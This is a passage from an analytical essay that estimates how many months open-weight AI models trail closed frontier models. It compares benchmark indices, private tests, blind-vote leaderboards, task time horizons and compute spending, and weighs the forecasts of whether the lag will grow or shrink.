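| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 128.1 |

On these scores, Llama 3.1 405B was slightly behind GPT-4o and ahead of Claude 3 Opus, so looking back gives the same 71-day lag behind GPT-4o.

Epoch AI treated Llama 3.1 405B as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading closed model of the time, because a two-point difference was within the margin of error. By that rule, the lag was then zero until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. The rule also shortens the forward-looking lag. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 in May 2024 against GPT-4's 126, so Epoch AI counted it as catching up after about 14 months, two months before Llama 3.1 405B appeared.

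The choice of tests can matter just as much. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses the look-back method with a 2026 version of the Intelligence Index, applied to every model since 2023. The widest lag it finds is 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, which it places level with Claude 3 Opus. On Epoch AI's scores, V3 was more than five points better than Claude 3 Opus. The first closed models to reach V3's level on those scores were OpenAI's first o1 models, released in September 2024, so the lag was about three and a half months.

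The Intelligence Index is probably the less reliable guide to 2024. Its tests are hard enough to separate the models of 2026, so older models score close together near the bottom of the scale, where their order is partly luck. The page acknowledges this problem for models from 2023. It also leaves out the small model Solar Mini because the index ranked it above models that were clearly stronger at the time.

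For 2026, the same method gives lags of 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and 3.4 months for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in June, both closer to Raschka's figures. The post *How far do open weights trail the frontier* repeated the look-back with Epoch AI's scores, and its curve differs noticeably from the curve based on the Intelligence Index.

### SemiAnalysis's three eras

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, replaced worn-out tests with new ones. They divided the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with software). For each era they chose popular tests and the leading models. They ran most of the tests themselves, set the best result on each test to 100, and averaged the scaled scores.

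The lag is the time open developers took to match the first closed model of the era, counted forward from that model's release. The first figure in the table is counted from March 2023, when OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers.

| Era | Closed model | First open model to match it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 update | 8.5 months |
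| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

Cloutier and colleagues concluded that the time open models take to catch up halves with each new era. They attribute this to a cycle in which one company makes an advance, and others work out how it was done and copy it.

Three eras provide only two comparisons, and the second is much closer to a halving of the lag if the third era starts with Opus 4.5 rather than GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because most experts regard it as the first reliable agent, although OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only 17 days later and it did better on their chosen tests. If the era starts with GPT-5.2, the lag falls from 8.5 months to 6, a drop of less than a third.

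The measured lag in the first era depends even more on the choice of tests. Cloutier and colleagues used school mathematics problems, short programming tasks, trivia questions and a harder version of MMLU. On these tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7 and Llama 2 70B averaged 39.9. But Epoch AI's index puts the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo at 112.6 and Llama 2 70B, released five weeks later, at 113.2. Mixtral reached 117.8 that December. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo is very uncertain, with a range of 108 to 121, but it suggests that open models caught up within about nine months of March 2023. In that case, the lag was almost no shorter in the second era.

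Raschka's figures for the second era also differ from those of Cloutier and colleagues. Both studies measure from 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview. On the Progress Index, R1 took 130 days to match the level closed models had reached on that date. On Cloutier and colleagues' tests, the original R1 was 12.1 points short, and open developers did not close the gap until the May 2025 update. If open models needed only about four months in the reasoning era, they did not catch up faster in the agent era, when they needed 4.8 months.

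The third era has better support, since Kimi K2.6 also scored higher than Opus 4.5 on Epoch AI's index, with 151.6 points against 149.9. But Opus 4.5 was the first model of that era and no longer the frontier when K2.6 came out in April 2026, because Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the third era, down from every 213 days in the first.

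They consider the objection that Anthropic and OpenAI might now spend longer on safety tests before a release, which would make open developers look faster than they are. They answer that delays are not new. GPT-4 was finished 218 days before its release, and they estimate at most about 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos model and the release of Claude Fable. If those figures are right, the delay before release has not grown, so longer testing cannot explain why the time to close the gap fell.

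They also concede that their composite score is an imperfect measure of real work. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on it, but SemiAnalysis' staff still prefer Fable for their own work. On the Progress Index, K3 matched a closed model from April, and Fable 5 scored clearly higher.

SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the question. Its article advertises the financial forecasts it sells for Anthropic and OpenAI, and buyers of those forecasts would value a simple rule for how quickly the two companies lose their lead. That is no reason to dismiss the measurements, but the firm picked the eras, models and tests when the results were already largely known, so a halving rule needs more evidence than two comparisons.

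A forecast from another company shows how misleading such trends can be. Doubleword's *Prediction* extended a trend line for one index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. When Doubleword repeated the calculation for 18 measures, the average lag was flat at just under five months. The lag on coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other measures had grown moderately. On 3 December, the forecast date, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

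### The estimates compared

The table lists the main estimates in order of publication.

| Study | Method | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, reported by TIME | Individual tests and training compute | November 2024 | About a year; 16 months to match GPT-4 |
| Epoch AI | ECI, averaged over score levels since January 2023; near ties count | October 2025 | 3.5 months (range 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI | ECI, averaged over days from January to May 2026; near ties count | May 2026 | 4 months; 6 if the open model must score higher |
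| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Look-back at release, Intelligence Index | June 2026 | 9.8 months in December 2024; 2.2 to 3.4 months in 2026 |
| Doubleword | Average over 18 measures | Mid-2026 | Just under 5 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Time to match the first closed model of each era, on chosen tests | August 2026 | 8.5 months for reasoning; 4.8 or 6 months for agents |
| Raschka | Look-back at release, Progress Index | December 2026 | 64 to 175 days at release; 93 days on 3 December |

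## Do hidden tests and blind votes show the same lag?

Open-weight models look further behind on tests whose questions developers cannot see, and closer when people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. In blind votes that July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 tied with one of OpenAI's best models in general conversation and came first at building web pages.

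### How a public test loses its value

Most benchmarks are public so that anyone can reproduce the results. Their questions and answers spread to web pages, code repositories and forums, and developers pick them up, often unintentionally, when they gather training text from the web.

Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model can solve 60% of them without having seen the answers. If 20 random questions were in its training text and it memorised their answers, it will score 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. If the best closed model gains two points a month on that test, the extra eight points make the lag look four months shorter.

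A developer can also tune a model towards a test without training on its questions, by trying many versions, keeping the ones that score best, and adding training tasks that resemble the benchmark's. This improves the model, but mostly at that kind of task.

Private tests prevent most memorisation, but few are completely private, because testing a closed model requires sending the questions to its owner's computers. Testers can run an open-weight model on their own computers.

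### Seventeen benchmarks compared

The people who run the WeirdML benchmark made the 2026 comparison using nine public and eight private benchmarks, with most of the scores taken from Epoch AI's collection. On most tests they set a threshold at every 5% of the score. For each threshold, they counted the months between the releases of the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross it. For example, DeepSeek-R1 crossed several thresholds 4.3 months after o1-preview had.

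The method produced about 110 measurements of the lag. The lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. Because the public and private tests share no benchmarks, the researchers think the trend is probably real. They suspect that open-weight developers do not filter all test questions out of their training data and also train towards the tests.

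The 8 to 10 months are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's average of four months, because the method behind them records how old each gap was when an open-weight model closed it. When an open-weight model overtakes several closed models at once, the longer waits are counted too. One measurement for Kimi K2.5 was ten months, although the researchers say the model was less far behind than that. Comparing the public and private tests is more informative than either figure alone, because both use the same method.

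The lag on private tests probably looks too long for other reasons as well. To protect secret questions, testers often run open-weight models through hosting companies that promise not to store data. Some of these hosts run the models slightly wrong, which lowers the models' scores. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a private set of very hard maths problems, and the makers of the ARC-AGI puzzles had sent their "semi-private" questions through closed companies' services. Either could have raised closed models' scores. Testers also try more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to reach a given score first by luck.

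Some judgements were also subjective. Not every benchmark had results for every important model, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether a missing model would have changed a measurement. They overruled it several times, always to keep a measurement it would have dropped. Many of the older scores came from the developers.

The researchers nevertheless speculate that the lag is longer on real work than on private tests, because closed companies have more customers to learn from.

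### The same skill on a public and a private test

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoids the hosting problem by running open-weight models on cloud servers it sets up itself. It also commits to its benchmarks before seeing the results. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, at roughly the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek's own evaluations put it about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old.

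CAISI combines its tests much as Epoch AI does. On its scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

Two of CAISI's benchmarks test programming. SWE-bench Verified is public and consists of real bugs in popular software projects. PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, requires a model to rewrite a program in another language. The table combines those results with the ones in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers Zhipu's model from June.

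| Model | Weights | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 79% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Closed | 73% | 41% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 74% | 44% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public test, SWE-bench Verified, and by 34 on the private one, PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, drops just as far between the two tests, so the wider gap is weaker evidence than it seems that DeepSeek tuned its model towards the public test. Unless OpenAI's small model was tuned the same way, much of the difference must come from the tests themselves. SWE-bench Verified has become too easy to separate strong models from middling ones, which PortBench still does.

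Zhipu claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Cloutier and colleagues had found the same six-month lag between the two models using different tests.

Small choices can change such scores. CAISI used the prompt Zhipu recommends for maths problems, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on CAISI's maths tests without it.

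CAISI is also part of the Department of Commerce, which wants American models to win. When NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced the first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates". The published scores are less one-sided, since DeepSeek's V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's maths tests.

Artificial Analysis has also moved towards private tests. In September 2026 it gave them more weight in its Intelligence Index "to prevent gaming", and it dropped the science test GPQA Diamond because the best models were already close to the maximum score (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In October it rebuilt the index so that 60% of it rests on private questions or answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12.

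The 12-point gap was between Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet published. The best downloadable models that day scored 32, which put them 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. As with CAISI's tests, secrecy explains only part of the change. The gap was widest on two newly added tests, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are hard but which Artificial Analysis does not describe as private.

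### What blind votes measure

Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and then Arena, opened in 2023. Visitors write their own requests before they vote, so no fixed set of answers can leak. The chess-style ratings predict how often one model will beat another:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the difference between the two ratings.

| Difference in rating | Expected win rate of the stronger model |
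|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 30 | 54% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A model can therefore lead the ranking by 30 points and still lose almost half its comparisons.

According to Tunguz, the closed models pulled away again in 2026, starting with GPT-5.2 and Claude Fable 5, after the near parity that followed R1. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led Zhipu's GLM-5.1 by 31 points on the site's web development ranking.

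In July, Kimi K3 entered the ranking for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps) in first place, with 1,679 points. According to Mozilla, it led in six of the ranking's seven areas. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in the general text ranking and beat the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been at the frontier only weeks earlier.

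The gap is smaller in blind votes partly because voters can judge how an answer reads more easily than whether it is right. Online workers overrated the copies of ChatGPT in Gudibande and colleagues' experiment for the same reason. Most voters' requests are also probably short and fairly easy, so good models answer them about equally well.

### Llama 4 Maverick and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

A high rating from blind votes can also belong to a model that nobody can download. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1,417 for Maverick, second place at the time. Meta disclosed in the fine print that the rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, but it published the weights of a different version. The organisers said that Meta should have made this clearer. They changed their rules and added the public version, which came 32nd.

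Three weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond one model. They studied 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers and found that the site let a few companies test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before Llama 4. Google, OpenAI and Amazon also benefited.

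Choosing the best of several scores inflates a rating even if all the versions are equally good. If ten identical versions each received 3,000 votes against equal opponents, the top scorer would land about 10 points above its true rating by chance. Singh and colleagues estimated a much larger gain, about 100 points for ten versions. A gain that large requires versions that differ in quality, so the company is partly finding its best model. This is harmless if the company then releases that model, but Meta did not release the one it tested.

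Singh and colleagues also found that closed models received 61.4% of the vote data. OpenAI received about 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. The organisers showed some companies' models far more often than others and had quietly retired 205 of the 243 models, most of them open.

The data is valuable because developers can train on it. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, and its win rate on a test made from Arena requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Access to this data gives the large closed companies a better chance to learn what voters like, so the votes may exaggerate their lead over open models.

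Most of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking and began to investigate after it noticed that the site rarely showed one of them. The organisers disputed the findings. They said that every developer may submit models, so a company that tests more versions gets no special treatment, and that it makes no sense to publish scores for models the public cannot use. They also argued that any lucky advantage fades as new votes arrive after a release. New votes do correct for luck, but they do not help when the released model differs from the one tested, as with Maverick, or when one company receives much more data than another.

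### Longer tasks

Tests of longer tasks are closer to what people pay AI models to do. The research organisation METR gives models programming, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that it has timed skilled people doing. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model is expected to complete in half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon usually needs much less than two hours for a two-hour task.

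The table uses the time horizons that METR published in June 2025. It compares each open-weight model with the newest record-setting closed model whose horizon it had passed.

| Open-weight model | Horizon | Closed model it had passed | Horizon | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 18 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 18 minutes | 6 months |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 27 minutes | o1-preview, September 2024 | 22 minutes | 4 months |
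| DeepSeek-R1 update, May 2025 | 31 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet update, October 2024 | 29 minutes | 7 months |

METR later put Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, at just under an hour. That was level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had come out more than eight months earlier. As in the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest at R1 and longer afterwards. The two results are not independent, though, because METR's horizons were one of the 17. The estimates are also imprecise. METR's range for the R1 update runs from 13 to 64 minutes, which includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 54 minutes, so a lag of three months is also possible. METR had spent only about a day getting the best out of each model.

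We can learn little about 2026 from METR's figures. Kimi K2 Thinking was still the newest open-weight model on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* when METR updated the page in May. To test an open model, METR has to find a host that runs it correctly and stores no data. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's larger set take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026), and METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable.

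Mozilla fitted trend lines to METR's data and estimated a lag of 4.4 months, with the horizon of open models doubling every 3.9 months and that of closed ones every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, so the fit implies about seven hours for open models. That is seven times the longest horizon METR had recorded for an open model, unless it measured newer ones over the summer. Because the estimate extrapolates so far, it is much weaker than the measurements for 2025.

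Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 points on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' test of professional knowledge work, which means it wins about 63% of comparisons. According to Mozilla, this was the largest rating gap among the tests both models had taken. K3 came much closer on Terminal-Bench, scoring 88.3 against 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But most of these scores came from the developers' own tests.

In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi guessed that K3 was about six months behind overall, and at least four. He expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks, partly because the published scores came from its most expensive setting, which uses many more tokens than its closed rivals use in similar tests.

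### The abilities with the longest lag

Open models were closest to closed ones in the months after R1 on tests, votes and task lengths. Over the rest of 2025, the votes stayed nearly level while private tests and METR's tasks showed a growing lag. Open models may have kept pace at pleasant, competent answers but fallen behind at long or unusual work, which would explain the difference.

CAISI's November 2025 tests of Kimi K2 Thinking fit this explanation. The model beat GPT-5 on one set of competition maths problems, 93.1% to 91.8%, and was half a point behind on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But it solved 56.2% of SWE-bench Verified, well below the 66.7% for Claude Opus 4, which came out that May.

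The October 2026 results from Artificial Analysis show a similar split among newer models:

| Test | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond: expert questions in many subjects | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 37% | 31 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science: research tasks on a computer | GPT-6 Astra, 63% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 34% | 29 |
| CritPt: research-level physics | GPT-6 Astra, 72% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 45% | 27 |
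| FrontierCode 2.0: code a project's maintainer would accept | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 28% | 18 |

The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests general computer work. So open-weight models do not trail on every task that involves long sequences of commands, but they trail most when a task also needs specialist knowledge. Even Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 58% on the knowledge half of HLE-Diamond, compared with 78% on the reasoning half. Distillation also transfers knowledge less well than other capabilities.

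Hacking is another weak point, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3 only on that skill.

Open models also have trouble with very long documents. On a test that asks the model to find several facts hidden in a million-token text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%, according to Mozilla. Visitors who vote on short answers would not notice this difference, though a lawyer searching a large case file would.

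## What lets developers with less computing power keep up?

Anthropic spent about eleven times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet in 2026 CAISI judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to be only about six months behind the best American models.

Developers with less compute probably keep up mostly by learning from the leaders. They can see which methods work without running the experiments that failed, and they can train on stronger models' answers. They also invent methods that save compute, but the leaders can use most of those too. Closed companies keep some of their best models private, so their real lead is longer than the published lag.

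### A tenfold difference in spending

Epoch AI compiled the figures below, in millions of dollars. The two Chinese companies' figures come from documents they published for their stock market listings in January 2026. Anthropic's come from press reports, which are less certain.

| Spending on compute | Anthropic, all of 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Zhipu, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
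| Research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |

At these rates, MiniMax would have spent $240 million in a full year and Zhipu $384 million, compared with Anthropic's $6.8 billion. On research and training alone, Anthropic spent about seven times as much as the two together.

The difference has grown since. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports 297 million dollars in research and development spending, and Zhipu's announcement of the same title reports 317 million. Including salaries and the cost of serving customers, the two companies together spent about 400 million dollars a quarter. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly 10 billion dollars in the third quarter, about 25 times as much. Anthropic's figure is for a later period and its spending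 quadruples every year, so adjusting for this lowers the ratio to about 15.

China's large companies are less far behind in computing power. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to spend more than 53 billion dollars on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about 80 billion in 2025. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and estimates that sanctions make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies.

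Suppose a model's ability depended only on compute. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be where the leader was when it had a tenth of what it has now:

lag in years = log(leader's compute / follower's compute) / log(leader's yearly growth)

If computing power grows fourfold each year, a tenfold difference corresponds to a lag of log 10 / log 4 = 1.66 years, or 20 months. A six-month lag corresponds to only a twofold difference, so something else must make up for the remaining factor of about five.

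Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, wrote that open models had stayed much closer to proprietary ones than he expected. He wondered whether this was because ability rises with the logarithm of compute, so that each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. That would explain why the score gap stays steady as long as the ratio of compute does, but not why the lag is so short, because the formula above holds whatever the shape of the curve.

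### Methods that save compute

DeepSeek invented two of the best-known methods for saving compute. One, multi-head latent attention (MLA), reduces the memory needed for attention, the step in which a language model looks back over the earlier tokens before it writes the next. To avoid repeating work, a model normally stores lists of numbers for every earlier token, and in a long text these take up much of the processor's memory. With MLA, the model stores one much shorter list for each token and learns how to recover what it needs from it. The same processor can then handle longer texts or more users at once.

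The other method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. To know which answers to encourage, the training program has to judge whether an answer was better than expected. In the older method, PPO, a second large model predicts what to expect. In GRPO, the model answers the same problem several times, and the program compares each answer with the group:

advantage = (answer's reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

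If two of eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The right answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, so training makes the right ones more likely. The developer no longer has to train or store the second model.

DeepSeek used both methods for R1. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), compared with a guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. The tenfold saving is uncertain because the figure for o1 assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and used little compute for post-training. DeepSeek also had o1's example to follow, so its own inventions don't explain the whole saving.

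Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's essay on the subject, doubts that developers with less compute invent faster than the leaders. A shortage of chips pushes them towards risky ideas that a company planning a far more expensive training run may avoid, but testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Ho points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern large language models, the rules for predicting how they improve with scale, and reasoning models.

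Developers can save some compute by using it where it improves a model more. Zhipu built GLM-5.3 with the same design and size as GLM-5.2 but gave it another month of larger-scale post-training. Zhipu says the new model completed over 50% more of the tasks in a coding test. The comparison is fairly clean because only the post-training changed, but Zhipu wrote the test and was reporting to its investors.

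### Learning which experiments to skip

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on research compute in 2024, but only 9.6% of it on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went into experiments, artificial training data and other research. A competitor with a tenth of the budget could in principle build the same models if it knew in advance which experiments would succeed.

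Competitors learn from published papers, gossip and researchers who change jobs. Sometimes they only need to know that something is possible. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after the first runner did it.

A competitor can build a similar program from only a general description of the leading one, as happened with AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind presented its results in late 2020 but described only the general design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, which may have used about half as much compute. On a scale where 100% means a perfect match with the real shape, RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2%. The team did not know AlphaFold 2's detailed design or how it had been trained, because DeepMind did not publish either until the day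 RoseTTAFold came out.

Reasoning models spread faster. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1, and several other companies released reasoning models within months. Ho heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the method in about two weeks.

Interconnects describes R1 as a quick switch to a new method, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 as the result of scaling up methods that everyone already knew, which makes K3 harder to explain by a single borrowed idea. Lambert observes that Chinese developers openly build on their competitors' published work, whereas researchers in Silicon Valley swap secrets privately with friends. Zhipu, for example, adopted GRPO from DeepSeek, though it now uses a different method for very long tasks.

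If followers can skip experiments, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs. Denain and Wu found that this share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Zhipu, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share is high partly because its final runs include an expensive video model. Without its video models the share falls to 12.2%, which is somewhat too low because the research total still includes work on video. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. Both Chinese companies still spend most of their research compute outside final runs, so they have not been able to skip most of the work.

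### Why shared knowledge also helps the leaders

OpenAI and Anthropic can read DeepSeek's papers as easily as Zhipu can. Researchers who leave OpenAI for smaller companies take knowledge with them, but others move from universities, which have little compute, to the richest companies. Ho argues that if both sides gain equally from an idea, a tenfold difference in compute stays the same. Even a company that understood a new method the day it was released would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept improving.

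Ho also cites research on how companies benefit from each other's work. It found that a company's market value rises by 2 to 3% when others in its field raise their research spending by 10%. Ho admits that market value is not directly comparable with an AI model's ability, but he considers the effect far too small to offset a tenfold difference.

However, the lag can be shorter even if the ratio of compute stays constant. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for any given ability to a third every year, and that all developers learned them at the same time. With compute also growing fourfold a year, the leader would improve as if its compute grew twelvefold. By the formula above, a tenfold difference in compute would then cause a lag of 11 months instead of 20. The follower would still be just as many points behind, but it would reach each level sooner after the leader.

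Distillation mainly helps developers that are behind. Ho guesses that it saves severalfold, but not tenfold, in computing power. If it saved fivefold, a tenfold difference in computing power would shrink to twofold, which means a lag of six months. That agrees with the measurements, but other savings could add up to the same amount. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts do not think this is the only explanation for the narrowing gap.

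### Models held back from sale

The published lag is measured from the date a closed company releases a model, even if the company had it earlier. If the rumour about Anthropic is true, it could build reasoning models in the autumn of 2024 but didn't release its first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, until February 2025. Going by release dates, DeepSeek had a reasoning model a month before Anthropic. Some of Anthropic's delay was probably the ordinary work of turning an experiment into a finished product.

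Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has warned that the gap between China and the United States may be growing because American companies have many unreleased models. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that he also thinks enthusiasm for Chinese open models is misleading, since benchmarks cover only models the public can use.

OpenAI and Anthropic now release models much more often than they used to, which gives competitors less time to match each one. SemiAnalysis also found no sign that the wait before release has grown. So although delays hide part of the lead, they can't explain why the lag stayed short as the difference in spending grew.

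### Why the lag may grow

Some forecasts of the lag have been too short and others too long. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted in spring 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, while the United States kept its lead in chips. The United States did keep that lead, but Chinese models were still months behind on METR's tests of long tasks in November 2025. In February 2026, Lambert thought open models would most likely stay six to nine months behind. After Kimi K3 came out in July, Interconnects estimated the lag at perhaps three to five months.

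Spending is the main reason to expect a longer lag. The four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in one year, according to Brookings. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while Zhipu's research spending rose by only a third between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. MiniMax's more than doubled, but that is still slower growth than at Anthropic or OpenAI.

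In mid-2026, Interconnects predicted that Chinese developers publishing their weights could run into funding trouble before the end of the year, and that the effects would appear in their models three to nine months later. Zhipu lost 2.1 billion yuan in the first half of the year and ended June with about 4 billion in cash, enough for about a year at that rate. MiniMax had enough for more than two years. However, Zhipu's revenue had grown fivefold in a year, and it can still borrow.

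Chinese companies had relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, on chips rented in data centres outside China, and on the answers of American models. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, wrote that Washington and the American AI companies moved to block all three in November 2026, and estimated that this widened the American lead from between three and six months to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives nine months as the upper limit.

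AI could widen the leading developers' advantage by speeding up AI research. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI. The company with the strongest models and the most chips can use the most AI to develop its next model. Developers that are behind can also use AI in their research, but their models are weaker. Zhipu says that an agent running on GLM-5.3 halved the time its engineers needed to develop certain low-level routines.

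Leading companies could also stop selling their strongest models, which would leave competitors nothing to copy or study.

In 2027, Chinese developers will release models trained under the new restrictions, with less access to American chips and to answers from American chatbots. If these models trail proprietary ones by more than nine months on private benchmarks, the lag is growing.

### Why the lag may shrink

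The leading developers' computing power cannot outgrow the rest of the industry's forever. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so Anthropic and OpenAI can keep growing faster than that only by taking a larger share of the chips. Companies already spend nearly a trillion dollars a year on AI infrastructure, and Epoch AI argues that speeding up chip production much further would require dramatic economic changes.

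Money could also run short. When Anthropic announced 50 billion dollars of data centre investment in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than 9 billion dollars a year. Epoch AI traced nearly 50 billion dollars of borrowing linked to the project. Investors have been willing to lend so far, but the next projects will cost more.

A slowdown among the leaders would shrink the lag only if followers kept increasing their compute fast enough to narrow the gap. If the gap stays tenfold, the formula gives a lag of 20 months when the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and 30 months when it grows 2.5-fold.

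Chinese chips may help China narrow the gap in computing power. Zhipu runs its models on more than 100,000 of them and says its cost per token fell by 80% in the first eight months of 2026. But it describes using these chips to serve customers, not to train its main models, and says their limited memory makes very long texts hard to handle. DeepSeek planned a large order of Huawei chips in September, though component shortages could delay it, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Ho thinks China is unlikely to narrow the gap much within two or three years but is less sure about the longer run.

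Anthropic has described one possible outcome for 2028 in which the United States has a commanding lead and another in which Chinese developers are close to the frontier. It says the US lead requires tighter chip controls and less distillation, both of which would also protect Anthropic's own business.

Open models could narrow the gap even if Chinese developers fell behind, because a company with plenty of compute can publish the weights of its models. Amazon and Meta have both done so, although neither published a model that beat the best Chinese one. Another breakthrough like reasoning would also help narrow the gap if it saved a lot of compute and outsiders could reproduce it quickly.

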